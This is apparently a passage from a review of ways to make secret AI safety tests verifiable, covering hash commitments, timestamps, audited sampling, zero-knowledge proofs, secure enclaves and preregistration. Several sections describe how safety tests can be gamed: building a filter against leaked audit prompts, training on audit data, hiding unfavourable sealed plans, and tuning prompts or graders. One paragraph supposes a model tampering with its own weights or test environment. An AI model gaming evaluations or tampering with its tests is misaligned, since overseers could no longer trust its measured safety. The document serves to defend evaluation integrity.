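Small faults in a test matter when passing requires almost no unsafe responses. A perfectly safe system would miss AILuminate's "Excellent" grade if the grader wrongly flagged 13 of its 12,000 responses. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their grader has a high rate of false alarms, and no system had reached the top grade when they wrote. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from unsafe responses and how much from grader errors.

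The other grades are less sensitive because they compare a system with the reference. Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms affect both, which greatly reduces the error, but some can remain. Suppose the tested system's true unsafe rate is 1% and the reference's is 4%. The ratio is 0.25, which earns "Very Good". If false alarms add 4 percentage points to each rate, the measured rates are 5% and 8%, so the ratio rises to 0.63 and the grade falls to "Good".

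Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the secret tests. Scale AI ranks models and also supplies training data to their developers. Truong and colleagues warn that its training data and its tests may share patterns, which would favor its clients. AILuminate has potential conflicts of interest too. Its contributors include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, and sponsoring companies could choose to have their systems included in the first published results. Secret prompts make favoritism harder to rule out, though none of this is evidence of cheating.

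Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's prompts, answers and scoring thresholds private, but publish what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it measures this well. They compare this approach with the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose owner protects the questions but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

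In some economic models, hiding part of a scoring rule leads people to spread their effort more widely. For example, a developer who does not know how much each hazard counts has a reason to work on all of them. This result depends on the models' assumptions, and openness can be better if developers respond by making real improvements. Publishing a test's design also makes the test easier to trust, but developers can learn from it what kinds of prompts to expect and may overfit to that style.

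Releasing some prompts allows a more direct check. AILuminate's practice and official sets are random draws from one pool, so outsiders can estimate the quality of the secret official set from the practice prompts they can read. If reviewers examined 500 random practice prompts and found 5% faulty, they could expect roughly 3% to 7% of the official prompts to be faulty. They would not know which ones, but they could judge whether there were enough to affect a grade.

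MLCommons could do something similar by publishing its grader's verdicts on a small random sample of responses to prompts it plans to retire. Reviewers could then measure the grader's false alarms themselves. A very large sample would be risky because a developer might use it to train a copy of the grader.

Evaluators can also publish a secret set once they stop using it. MLCommons has reserved the right to release its prompts, and it already requires companies to label results from retired versions as obsolete. Publication would let outsiders find faulty items and recalculate old grades. But it would come too late for anyone who had relied on a wrong grade, and it would give developers more examples resembling the style of prompts still in use.

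## What can hashes, timestamps and secure hardware prove?

Hashes and timestamps can prove that a file existed by a given date and has not changed since. Secure hardware can prove which program processed two parties' secret files, as long as both parties trust the company that made the hardware. These tools let outsiders check some claims about a secret test instead of trusting whoever holds it, but they cannot show that the test is good.

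### How a commitment works

A commitment fixes the contents of a file now so that its owner can reveal them later. Suppose an evaluator wants to be able to prove next year that it has not changed its test prompts since today:

1. The evaluator adds a salt, which is a long random number, to the file.
2. It runs the salted file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
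3. It publishes the hash and keeps the file and the salt secret.
4. It obtains a trusted timestamp for the hash.
5. Next year, it reveals the file and the salt.
6. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches the hash with the timestamp.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An evaluator can therefore spoil a commitment by accident, since saving the file in another program can change it invisibly. An evaluator who loses the salt also can no longer prove what was in the file.

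The salt is needed because a hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents. Suppose a company publishes the hash of its prediction that a new filter will have an attack success rate of 7%. Without a salt, a competitor could hash all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. A 16-byte salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a competitor trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to rule out just one of those 101 predictions.

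Even a very large file needs a salt if other people have copies of it. If a company commits to a publicly available model without a salt, anyone who has downloaded the model can recognize it from the hash.

If the evaluator uses one hash for the whole file, it has to reveal everything or nothing. To reveal prompts individually, it can give each of its 1,000 prompts a separate salt and hash, list the hashes in a second file, and timestamp the hash of that list. It can then reveal prompt 417 and keep the other 999 secret by publishing the prompt, its salt and the list. Readers hash the prompt with its salt, find the result on line 417, and check that the list's hash matches the timestamped one.

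Each prompt needs its own salt. If all the prompts shared one, revealing a single prompt would also reveal the salt for the rest, and a developer could then check whether a guessed prompt was in the test.

Gracia (2026) used this method to seal predictions in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*. Gracia's software lists twenty medical research topics that it predicts will grow quickly, and the outcomes will not be known until 2029 or 2030. In the two most recent of six sealed lists, each topic has its own 16-byte salt and hash, so Gracia can reveal one prediction without revealing the others.

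### Who vouches for the date?

A hash contains no date, so an evaluator could compute one today and claim to have computed it last year. Someone else has to vouch for the time. The common ways of dating a file differ mainly in whom a reader has to trust.

| Record | Whom a reader must trust | How the date could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit date | The author | The author can enter any date |
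| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority that signs it | The authority, or a thief with its signing key, could sign a false date |
| Public registry | The registry's operator | The operator could alter the record |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network as a whole | Someone would have to rewrite part of the ledger |

Programmers use Git to track versions of their files. Each saved version, or commit, carries a date that comes from the author's computer and that the author can set freely. If the author uploads the commit to a public website, the site may record when it arrived, but readers have to trust the site.

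RFC 3161 is an internet standard for timestamps. The evaluator sends a hash of a file, but not the file itself, to a timestamp authority, often a company, which adds the time and signs both. A registry usually holds the plan itself, which makes it easier to find and read, although some registries let researchers keep it private for years.

OpenTimestamps does not rely on a single organization. Its servers combine many users' hashes into one and record that in a Bitcoin transaction. Thousands of computers hold copies of Bitcoin's ledger, and changing an old entry would require enormous computing power. But the ledger's dates are only accurate to within a few hours, and until the hash is in the ledger, a user has only the server's promise to record it.

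A team can combine these services to get both a precise time from an authority and a hard-to-forge record in the ledger. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) did this for an experiment on how two language models turn written theories into programs. Panossian finished the plan on 4 August 2026 and sealed it with an RFC 3161 timestamp and receipts from three OpenTimestamps servers. The published paper reprints the sealed text exactly, including three statements that later events made false.

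During the second half of the experiment, the program that checked the stored timestamp files timed out, and Panossian had to repeat three runs. This broke the plan's rule allowing only one attempt. Panossian disclosed it, and none of the checks on the data failed.

### What a date leaves open

A timestamp cannot show that a plan was the only one. Suppose a team seals ten plans for ten analyses, carries out all of them, and reveals only a plan that gave a positive result. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

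1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

The plan the team reveals will have a genuine hash and timestamp, and a reader who sees only that plan will think the risk of a false positive was 5%. Ten analyses of the same data would usually share some errors, so the true risk would be lower than 40%. If the team disclosed all ten, it could bring the overall risk back to about 5% by using a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each.

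Sealed predictions are even easier to abuse. A company can seal one prediction that its filter will pass a test and another that it will fail, then reveal only the correct one.

Readers need to know how many files a team sealed. A registry can show this if it lists everything the team has filed, but OpenTimestamps can't because it records hashes without names. Gracia announced all six lists before their outcomes were known and discloses any withdrawal in a later sealed record, but readers have to trust Gracia that there are no other lists.

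A timestamp also cannot show that nobody had seen the data. Researchers could run an experiment, seal a plan that fits the results, and then pretend to start. In an experiment comparing two wordings of a theory, Panossian made this harder by letting sixteen random bits decide which wording went where. The bits came from NIST's public source of random numbers, which had not yet produced them when Panossian sealed the plan. Because the final data depended on those bits, the final data could not have existed at that point either.

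Even so, anyone with access to the two language models could have tried both wordings on them in private and then written a plan to suit the results. This is easy to do in AI research, whereas a medical researcher would struggle to run a secret trial first. There is little reason to suspect it here, because the plan's hypotheses clearly failed, with only 19 of 108 criteria coming out as predicted.

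Lastly, a sealed file may be wrong. Gracia writes that sealing proves "that a list existed at a date, not that it is right". In a test on past data, Gracia's software picked twenty topics for each of six years. Of these 120 picks, 85 went on to grow rapidly, compared with about 27 for random picks from the same candidates. The software picked some topics in more than one year, so the 85 successes cover only about 60 different topics. Gracia developed the software after those outcomes were known, so only the sealed lists can show whether it works.

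### Drawing a sample that nobody can rig

An evaluator can let outsiders check the quality of a secret test by revealing a random sample of its prompts, but an evaluator who chooses the sample could leave out the bad ones. Karamuk and colleagues designed their sampling method, NoCherry, so that no single party controls the choice:

1. The evaluator salts and hashes every prompt separately and signs the list of hashes.
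2. It sends the list to several servers run by independent organizations, which record when it arrived. The servers never see the prompts.
3. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon produces a new random number. The beacon is a network of computers that issues one every three seconds, and no single operator can predict or control the result.
4. The random number and the list together determine which prompts the evaluator must reveal.
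5. The evaluator reveals those prompts and their salts, and anyone can check that they are the right ones. A missing prompt counts as a failure.

A random sample of revealed prompts is more likely to expose widespread faults than rare ones. If an evaluator reveals a tenth of its prompts, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including a faulty prompt when fifty are faulty, but only a 10% chance when one is. Revealed prompts are no longer secret, so a larger sample leaves fewer for future tests.

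A dishonest evaluator could try the same trick as the team with ten plans by shuffling its prompts, registering several versions of the list, and showing only the version with the best sample. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are faulty and the sample contains 100, a single draw has a 35% chance of missing all the faulty ones. With five hidden draws, the chance that at least one misses them all is 88%.

Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by giving each audit a name in advance. Each server accepts only one list under that name, and the audit counts only if every required server has accepted the same list. One honest server is enough to stop a second list, even if all the others help the evaluator cheat. One is also enough to stop a false date, because every server would have to record a false date for it to succeed.

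The evaluator could still abandon a bad draw, blame a server failure and start again under a new name. To prevent this, auditors check what the servers received and require the evaluator to abide by it. But this means a real failure at one server can cause an honest audit to fail. In 140 trials with the best settings that Karamuk and colleagues tried, 14 did not complete at all three servers. In all 14, the researchers had delayed some messages by several seconds. They ran these trials on local servers, so the failure rate over the internet could differ.

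The method proves that the sample came from the committed list, but not that the list is complete or that the evaluator used those prompts in the test. An evaluator could commit to 1,000 good prompts and run the test with 1,000 others.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

Developers also have secrets to protect, such as a model's weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that use such proofs to certify AI models. The developer commits to a model, runs it on an auditor's test data, and proves that the model behind the commitment reached a certain score. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. After release, the developer can attach a similar proof to each answer to show customers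 that the answer came from the certified model.

To make the proof, the developer rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations covering every step the model takes on every test item. The developer then proves that it knows weights that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment. This takes far more computation than running the model and, according to Karamuk and colleagues, far more than their sampling method. They also point out that such a proof still needs a commitment made before the audit.

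Luck and colleagues found a more basic problem in July 2026. In many of the schemes, the developer can see the audit data before committing to a model. A dishonest developer can then choose training data that produces good results on those items. In one experiment, the resulting model scored over 99% on the audit data but less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

The proof in that experiment was valid, because the model did score over 99% on the audit items. Checking that the developer had trained the model properly would not have exposed the attack, since the cheating was in the choice of data rather than the training method. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data also failed to reveal it.

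Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if auditors used public test data, as the schemes' designers had suggested. The other three resisted the attack. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes works, and that they are criticizing how people interpret the proofs.

A developer who receives a safety test's 500 harmful prompts early could build a filter that blocks exactly those 500, commit to the filtered system, and truthfully prove an attack success rate of 0%. An honest developer would not do that, but might make smaller improvements in response to the prompts, which would also lower the measured rate.

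The remedy is for the developer to commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh test items that are independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues proved that a model that passes under these conditions also has the tested property on new data of the same kind, within a small margin of error. This is the simplest use of a holdout, with one system and one test.

In these schemes, the developer needs the test items to produce the zero-knowledge proof, so the proof hides the model but not the test. Luck and colleagues conclude that once the developer has learned a substantial part of the items, an auditor is unlikely to be able to reuse them safely. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to an auditor who can keep producing new test items than to one with a single valuable secret set.

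### What to commit, and in what order

For a safety test, the attack that Luck and colleagues describe and the problem of unreported plans suggest the following order:

1. The evaluator commits to the test items, the grader, the pass mark and the analysis code.
2. The developer commits to the complete system, before seeing any of the test items.
3. The evaluator runs the test and publishes the result, along with a list of every commitment that either side made for it.
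4. The evaluator reveals the analysis code and the pass mark at once, and the test items and the grader when it retires them.

The first two steps can happen in either order, because a commitment reveals nothing about the file. But both sides must commit before either learns anything about the other's files. Otherwise, an evaluator who had already seen how the system behaves could choose prompts to make it look better or worse.

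The commitment should include the grader because changing the grader can change the findings, as it did in Gringras's study. If the grader is a commercial language model, the evaluator does not have the weights and so cannot hash them. The evaluator can commit only to the model's name and version and the grading instructions, and must then trust the company not to change the model.

Evaluators should also freeze any outside data that the analysis uses. Gracia ran the same program on a database of medical papers before and after a routine update to the database. The program picked the same twenty topics both times but ranked eight of them differently. Without a hash of the original data, nobody could tell whether a difference like this came from the update or from a change to the program.

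The developer's commitment should cover more than the weights. A chatbot's behavior also depends on its standing instructions, filters and the settings that control how it chooses words, and a company could change any of these after the test. Hashing the weights is quick. Karamuk and colleagues' software hashes about 400 megabytes a second on a laptop, so a terabyte of weights would take about 40 minutes.

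A commitment to the system also helps show whether a company is selling the same version of a model that it submitted for testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that a company may have a commercial reason to sell a different version, because the one that does best on safety tests may be less useful to customers. It suggests giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A salted hash would do this, but customers who reach the model over the internet cannot hash the weights themselves. Those customers, and evaluators who test the model the same way, need some evidence that the committed version is the one answering them.

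### Hardware that keeps both sides' secrets

Protecting a developer's model conflicts with protecting an evaluator's prompts, which Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem. A secure enclave can address this by running the test without revealing either side's files to the other.

An enclave chip signs messages using secret numbers that its maker builds into it. The maker also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results. This signed record, called an attestation, lets users check which software is running before they send any data.

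An attestation is useful only if the user knows what the software does. Ideally, the source code is public, and anyone can build the program from it and get the same hash. The software must also be unable to leak data. If an administrator can log in to the enclave while it runs, for instance, the attestation offers little protection.

Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to extend this protection to two parties who do not want to share their files with each other:

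1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and test code.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks the software.
4. If necessary, each uploads a fake model or a fake test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
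5. Each uploads its code and its secret files.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the two parties agreed should have it.

The sixth step is awkward because the code itself may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each party black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can therefore approve code without reading all of it.

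### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced two tests of this kind on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one with prompts from AILuminate's unused reserve set. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests ran on a single graphics chip in Google's cloud and used PySyft, a program that manages the exchange of code and approvals.

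OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and graded the responses.

The participants published the method but no safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarizes AVERI's account, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures and took no payment. The pilot is evidence that such a test is possible, but outsiders learned nothing about the model's safety from it.

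In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried an earlier version with public material, using GPT-2 (an old open model) and five rows of a biology dataset. MINT Research reports that the computation took just over a minute. Neither side had secrets to protect in that trial, whereas the 2026 tests used a commercial model and secret prompts.

The usual case for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to read the data. This assumption is weaker here because Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model under test. Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, are open about three further gaps:

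- AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Rebuilding that code from open-source parts would have taken too much work, and AVERI accepted the test on those terms.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is public, however, and outsiders have validated the build process.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

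Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is true only if the uninspected code did nothing improper and Google's verification services worked as described. Nothing suggests that either condition failed, but the evaluators still relied partly on Google's honesty, as they would in an ordinary test.

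The pilot still protects against accidental leaks much better than a test through a company's API does. A leak from the enclave would probably require deliberate effort or a serious software flaw.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, citing measurements that NVIDIA published in 2023 for the type of chip they used. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which they hope to standardize. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so testing them this way will require groups of enclaves with encrypted connections between them. They name this as their next step.

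They also speculate that enclaves could help test highly capable models. If a model tried to tamper with its own weights or its test environment, they suggest, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop. But the chip hashes software as it loads, so a later change could go unnoticed unless the enclave kept checking.

Secrecy on both sides also makes the evaluator harder to check. Google could not see whether AVERI's prompts were fair, and nobody outside AVERI could review its grading. In a future test, the evaluator could commit to its prompts beforehand, have the enclave confirm that the test used them, and reveal a random sample afterwards. The enclave could also publish a salted hash of the weights it tested. If the company also served its customers from enclaves, those customers could check that they were getting the same model.

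## Does preregistration reduce inflated results?

Preregistration probably reduces inflated results if the plan is detailed and researchers follow it, but a bare registry entry seems to do little. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, psychology and economics, and nearly all of it compares studies that differ in more than whether they were preregistered.

### What a plan has to fix

Analysts can make a system look safer by making any of these eight choices after they see results:

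| Choice | How it can flatter a system | What the plan should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Test several versions and report the safest | The exact version and access date, or a hash of the weights |
| System prompt | Reword the model's standing instructions until it refuses more | The full text, word for word |
| Sampling | Pick the settings or random seed with the fewest failures | Every setting that controls how the model chooses words |
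| Attempts per item | Report one attempt after seeing that ten succeed more often | The number of attempts and how they combine into a score |
| Grader | Switch to a grader that finds fewer failures | The grader's version and instructions |
| Exclusions | Discard awkward responses as invalid | What counts as invalid, and what happens to those responses |
| Threshold | Move the pass mark after seeing the score | The pass mark and the statistical test |
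| Stopping rule | Stop when the running score looks good | The number of items, or the times of any early checks |

Two reasonable options for each of eight choices would give 256 versions of the same test. Some choices that look minor can change the result a lot. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks succeed and another 20 produce garbled responses. The attack success rate is 10% if the analyst counts the garbled responses as safe, 11% if the analyst drops them and 20% if the analyst counts them as failures.

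Stopping early can matter even more. If a defense has a true attack success rate of 10%, a test of 500 prompts has only about a 1% chance of measuring 7% or less. An evaluator who checks after the first 100 prompts, and stops if the rate is already that low, has a more than 20% chance of getting such a result.

Vaccaro offers a registration template for experiments with AI agents that covers most of these choices. It also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs of what the model received and produced.

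A plan can allow for surprises by stating in advance how the researchers will respond to them. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, for example, two language models grade each response, and a person decides the verdict if the models disagree on more than 25% of a round.

### Registered reports

In ordinary preregistration, researchers file a plan with a public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, and usually nobody reviews it. A registered report adds a journal's review and a promise to publish:

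1. The researchers send the journal their introduction and methods before they collect data.
2. Reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes, and the journal accepts or rejects the study.
3. The researchers carry out an accepted study.
4. The journal checks that they followed the plan, then publishes the paper whatever the results.

The promise is meant to prevent publication bias, in which studies with positive results are more likely to be published. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published but only 48% of negative ones. If half of all trials were positive, about two-thirds of the published trials would be positive, even if nobody had altered an analysis. A company that publishes only its good safety results creates the same bias.

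In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) trace a prototype of the format to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s, before the recent worries about psychology. They compared the journal's registered and unregistered papers over 17 years and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable practices.

### Heart trials before and after registration

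Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 published from 2000 on had, which meant naming a primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment.

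The treatment improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present those as their main results, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%.

All the later trials registered, so researchers' choices about whether to register cannot explain this drop. Other changes around 2000 might. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the drop. They do rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, because about 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo.

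The drop also appears among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. About half of the earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. The drop therefore isn't accounted for by the later trials' shift away from bodily measurements, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are often easier to improve than death rates. About half of the earlier trials judged a treatment by such a measurement, but only four of the later ones did.

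### Two different answers from psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but the researchers' choice of format might explain part of it, because teams that expect a negative result or doubt the study they are repeating gain the most from a promise to publish. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the preregistered plan from the effect of the promise to publish.

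van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, looked at plans without the promise. They took 193 preregistered studies, left out registered reports, and matched each study with an unregistered one from the same year that cited similar work. The share of positive results was almost the same, 69% with preregistration and 68% without. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could be due to chance.

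This result weakens the case for ordinary preregistration but does not settle the matter. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true share of positive results among preregistered studies could be anywhere from about 55% to 79%. The team also had to count results differently in the two groups, taking one result per registered hypothesis in preregistered studies but nearly every result in the results section of the others. The second method includes minor results, which may be positive less often than the main ones. That would make the unregistered studies look less inflated than they are.

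Preregistered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116 for studies that weren't preregistered. More of them had calculated how large a sample they needed (55% compared with 23%). But van den Akker and colleagues caution that researchers who choose to preregister may simply be more careful.

### Economics: the entry and the plan

Many economists call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Some researchers p-hack, meaning they try different analyses until one gives a significant result. If many do so, too many published results will be barely significant and too few will narrowly miss the 5% threshold.

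Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, looked for this pattern in 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals. Of those articles, 83 were preregistered, but only 44 had an analysis plan attached, because the main registry does not require one.

Registration alone made no clear difference. Among results close to the threshold for statistical significance, the share that fell just on the significant side was only 2 percentage points lower in registered articles than in unregistered ones. But among registered articles, that share was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. Publication bias also seemed weaker with a plan. Significant results were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to be published as other results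 when there was a plan, and 2.1 times as likely when there was only a registry entry.

Brodeur and colleagues call their comparison of registered articles with and without plans exploratory because they added it after registering their own study. Articles with plans did not look clearly better than articles that had never registered, so the gap may mean that authors who registered without a plan were unusually prone to p-hacking. The study also counted trials as "preregistered" if they registered at any time before they ended, and only 29 had registered before they began.

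### Plans that researchers do not follow

About a third of the estimates in the registered articles that Brodeur and colleagues studied used an outcome that the registration did not mention. Eight articles reported no registered outcome. Economics journals do not generally require authors to point out such changes, so a reader would have to compare the article with its registry entry to find them.

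Vague registrations make this comparison much less useful. Outcomes matched vague registrations slightly more often (74%) than specific ones (68%), probably because a phrase like "health outcomes" covers almost anything. A company that registers a test of "harmful behavior" could similarly report whichever harms its model handles best.

Researchers also leave experimental conditions and outcomes out of their papers. A 2016 study by Franco and others, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, compared published papers with the archived designs of the same experiments. About 40% of the studies did not report every experimental condition, and about 70% did not report every outcome.

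A changed plan does little harm if readers know about it. Van den Akker and colleagues dropped some hypotheses from their main comparison because including them seemed unfair in hindsight, then reported the result with and without them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* is stricter, presenting all the results of its fourth study as descriptive rather than confirmatory because the researchers had failed to record some hashes before the first run.

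### Preregistration in machine learning

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made an early case for preregistration in research on language software, where people rarely discussed it. They favor registered reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) compares the field with epidemiology, because both mostly analyze data rather than run clinical trials. This matters because the data often exist before the plan does, so the authors may already have looked at them.

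*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) suggests registering in two steps. Before training a model, researchers register the question, the data, the metric and the simpler methods they will compare the model with. Before opening the test data, they register the finished model and its settings. In a safety evaluation, the first step would keep a developer from redefining success during development, and the second from adjusting the system after seeing the test.

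Their example of the first problem is a study that tried to predict how widely people would share social media posts. One model predicted with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten shares, but a model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. The first task was easy because few posts get ten shares, so a model that always answers "no" is almost always right. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

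Hofman and colleagues interviewed machine-learning researchers who had used their preregistration template in a practice exercise. Several of the researchers might have reported inflated accuracy without it, but the interviews cannot show how much inflation the template removes.

A registered comparison can also keep researchers from crediting the wrong cause. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested instructions that tell a model to check its code as a scientist would test a theory. On a small model, the instructions raised the share of problems solved within eight tries from 34.8% to 56.7%. But the plan included a version with only the section headings, and that also scored 56.7%. On a leading model, the registered prediction of a 5-point gain failed, although the model already solved 95.1% of the problems without the instructions and had little room to improve.

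Preregistration does not catch faults in the test itself. *What Does a Harness Repair?* began with an apparent improvement that held up on fresh data. Later audits found that the test software had been sending the model the reference answers. Repeating the test could not have revealed this, because every run had the same fault.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a way to stop researchers from privately trying many prompts on a model and registering the one that worked:

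1. Settle the method on current models.
2. Register it, along with a rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model.
4. Run the registered method on that model and report the result.

To test the idea, the researchers chose two tasks with known answers and acted as someone who wanted a false result. In the first task, a model had to identify which of 100 peer reviews AI had written. All the reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the researchers took the true number to be zero. In the other task, the model compared 100 pairs of days from people's food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower in 49 pairs, but the imaginary researcher wanted the model to pick it more often, so that a diet program would seem to have worked.

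They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on each task. Some nudged the model, for instance by describing the diet program as promising. Others only changed the randomness of its answers or gave it ten items at once. A configuration produced a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

The researchers tested the configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, then registered their protocol on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false findings on GPT 5.4, the model just before it. Six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20, but one diet configuration did.

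GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models because it had come out shortly before the registration. Its omission does not seem to have made the result look better. Five configurations had produced false findings on the last listed model, GPT 5.3, and none of those findings recurred on Grok 4.20.

The researchers then ran the same configurations on five more new models. Across all 20 models, the next usable model blocked 17 of 23 false findings about reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 about diets (73%).

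Many of the diet findings were probably luck. With only 100 pairs, a model that chose by coin flip would reach the 53% bar about 31% of the time. The usual significance test would require 59%, and only 2 of the 184 valid diet results reached that. Overall, 24% of the diet results passed the 53% bar, while configurations that had passed on one model passed on the next 27% of the time, so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. The advantage disappeared on a new test because it was mostly noise, as with the best of twenty defenses.

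Bias was more persistent in the review task. Only 12% of its results were false findings, but a configuration that had produced one produced another on the next model 26% of the time. Asking for ten reviews at once produced a false finding on three models in a row, and the last of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13% of the human reviews as AI-written. Preregistering a test on the next model is a good way to remove lucky results, but a bias that several models share can survive it.

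The protection against false findings comes from committing to a configuration before the model exists. Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough on its own. On Grok 4.20, 5 of the 22 combinations of task and configuration produced false findings, so a researcher who could search freely would have found one.

The researchers also checked whether testing on the next model would miss real effects or cause long delays. When they added real effects of known size to the diet data, tests on the next model detected them about as often as repeat tests on the same model. The wait was short, with a median of about ten days between a randomly chosen date and the next release.

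A developer deciding whether to release a particular model cannot test a later one instead. But an outside evaluator could register its plan before it gets access to the model, or before the developer trains it. The method also suits broader claims, such as a claim that a defense works on models from several companies.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers argue that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report one. That is a good reason for restraint, but low cost also lets researchers run those trials privately before they register. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose such pilots, which helps honest researchers but does less to stop dishonest ones. A sealed test set offers stronger protection because researchers can't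 run pilots on prompts they don't have.

Registries make it harder to file many plans and reveal only the successful one. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes every plan public after a waiting period.

Another worry is that plans discourage exploration. Vaccaro answers that researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and rated the registered reports as more rigorous. However, they could judge only completed studies, not ideas that researchers had dropped because they were hard to plan.

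Losing exploration would be serious for safety, because testers often discover new failures by improvising. A registered test is better for measuring how often a known kind of failure occurs. Evaluators need both, and they should report any dangerous failure they find, even if it was not in the plan.

A single version of a test is also somewhat arbitrary, and registering it does not make it more typical. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of versions, with a rule for combining the results. For instance, an evaluator could commit to three system prompts and two graders, publish all six attack success rates, and base its decision on the highest.

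Sharing the code lets other people repeat the final analysis, but it doesn't show which prompts, models and graders the researchers tried and abandoned, so it doesn't replace a preregistered plan.

### Predicting the results before the test

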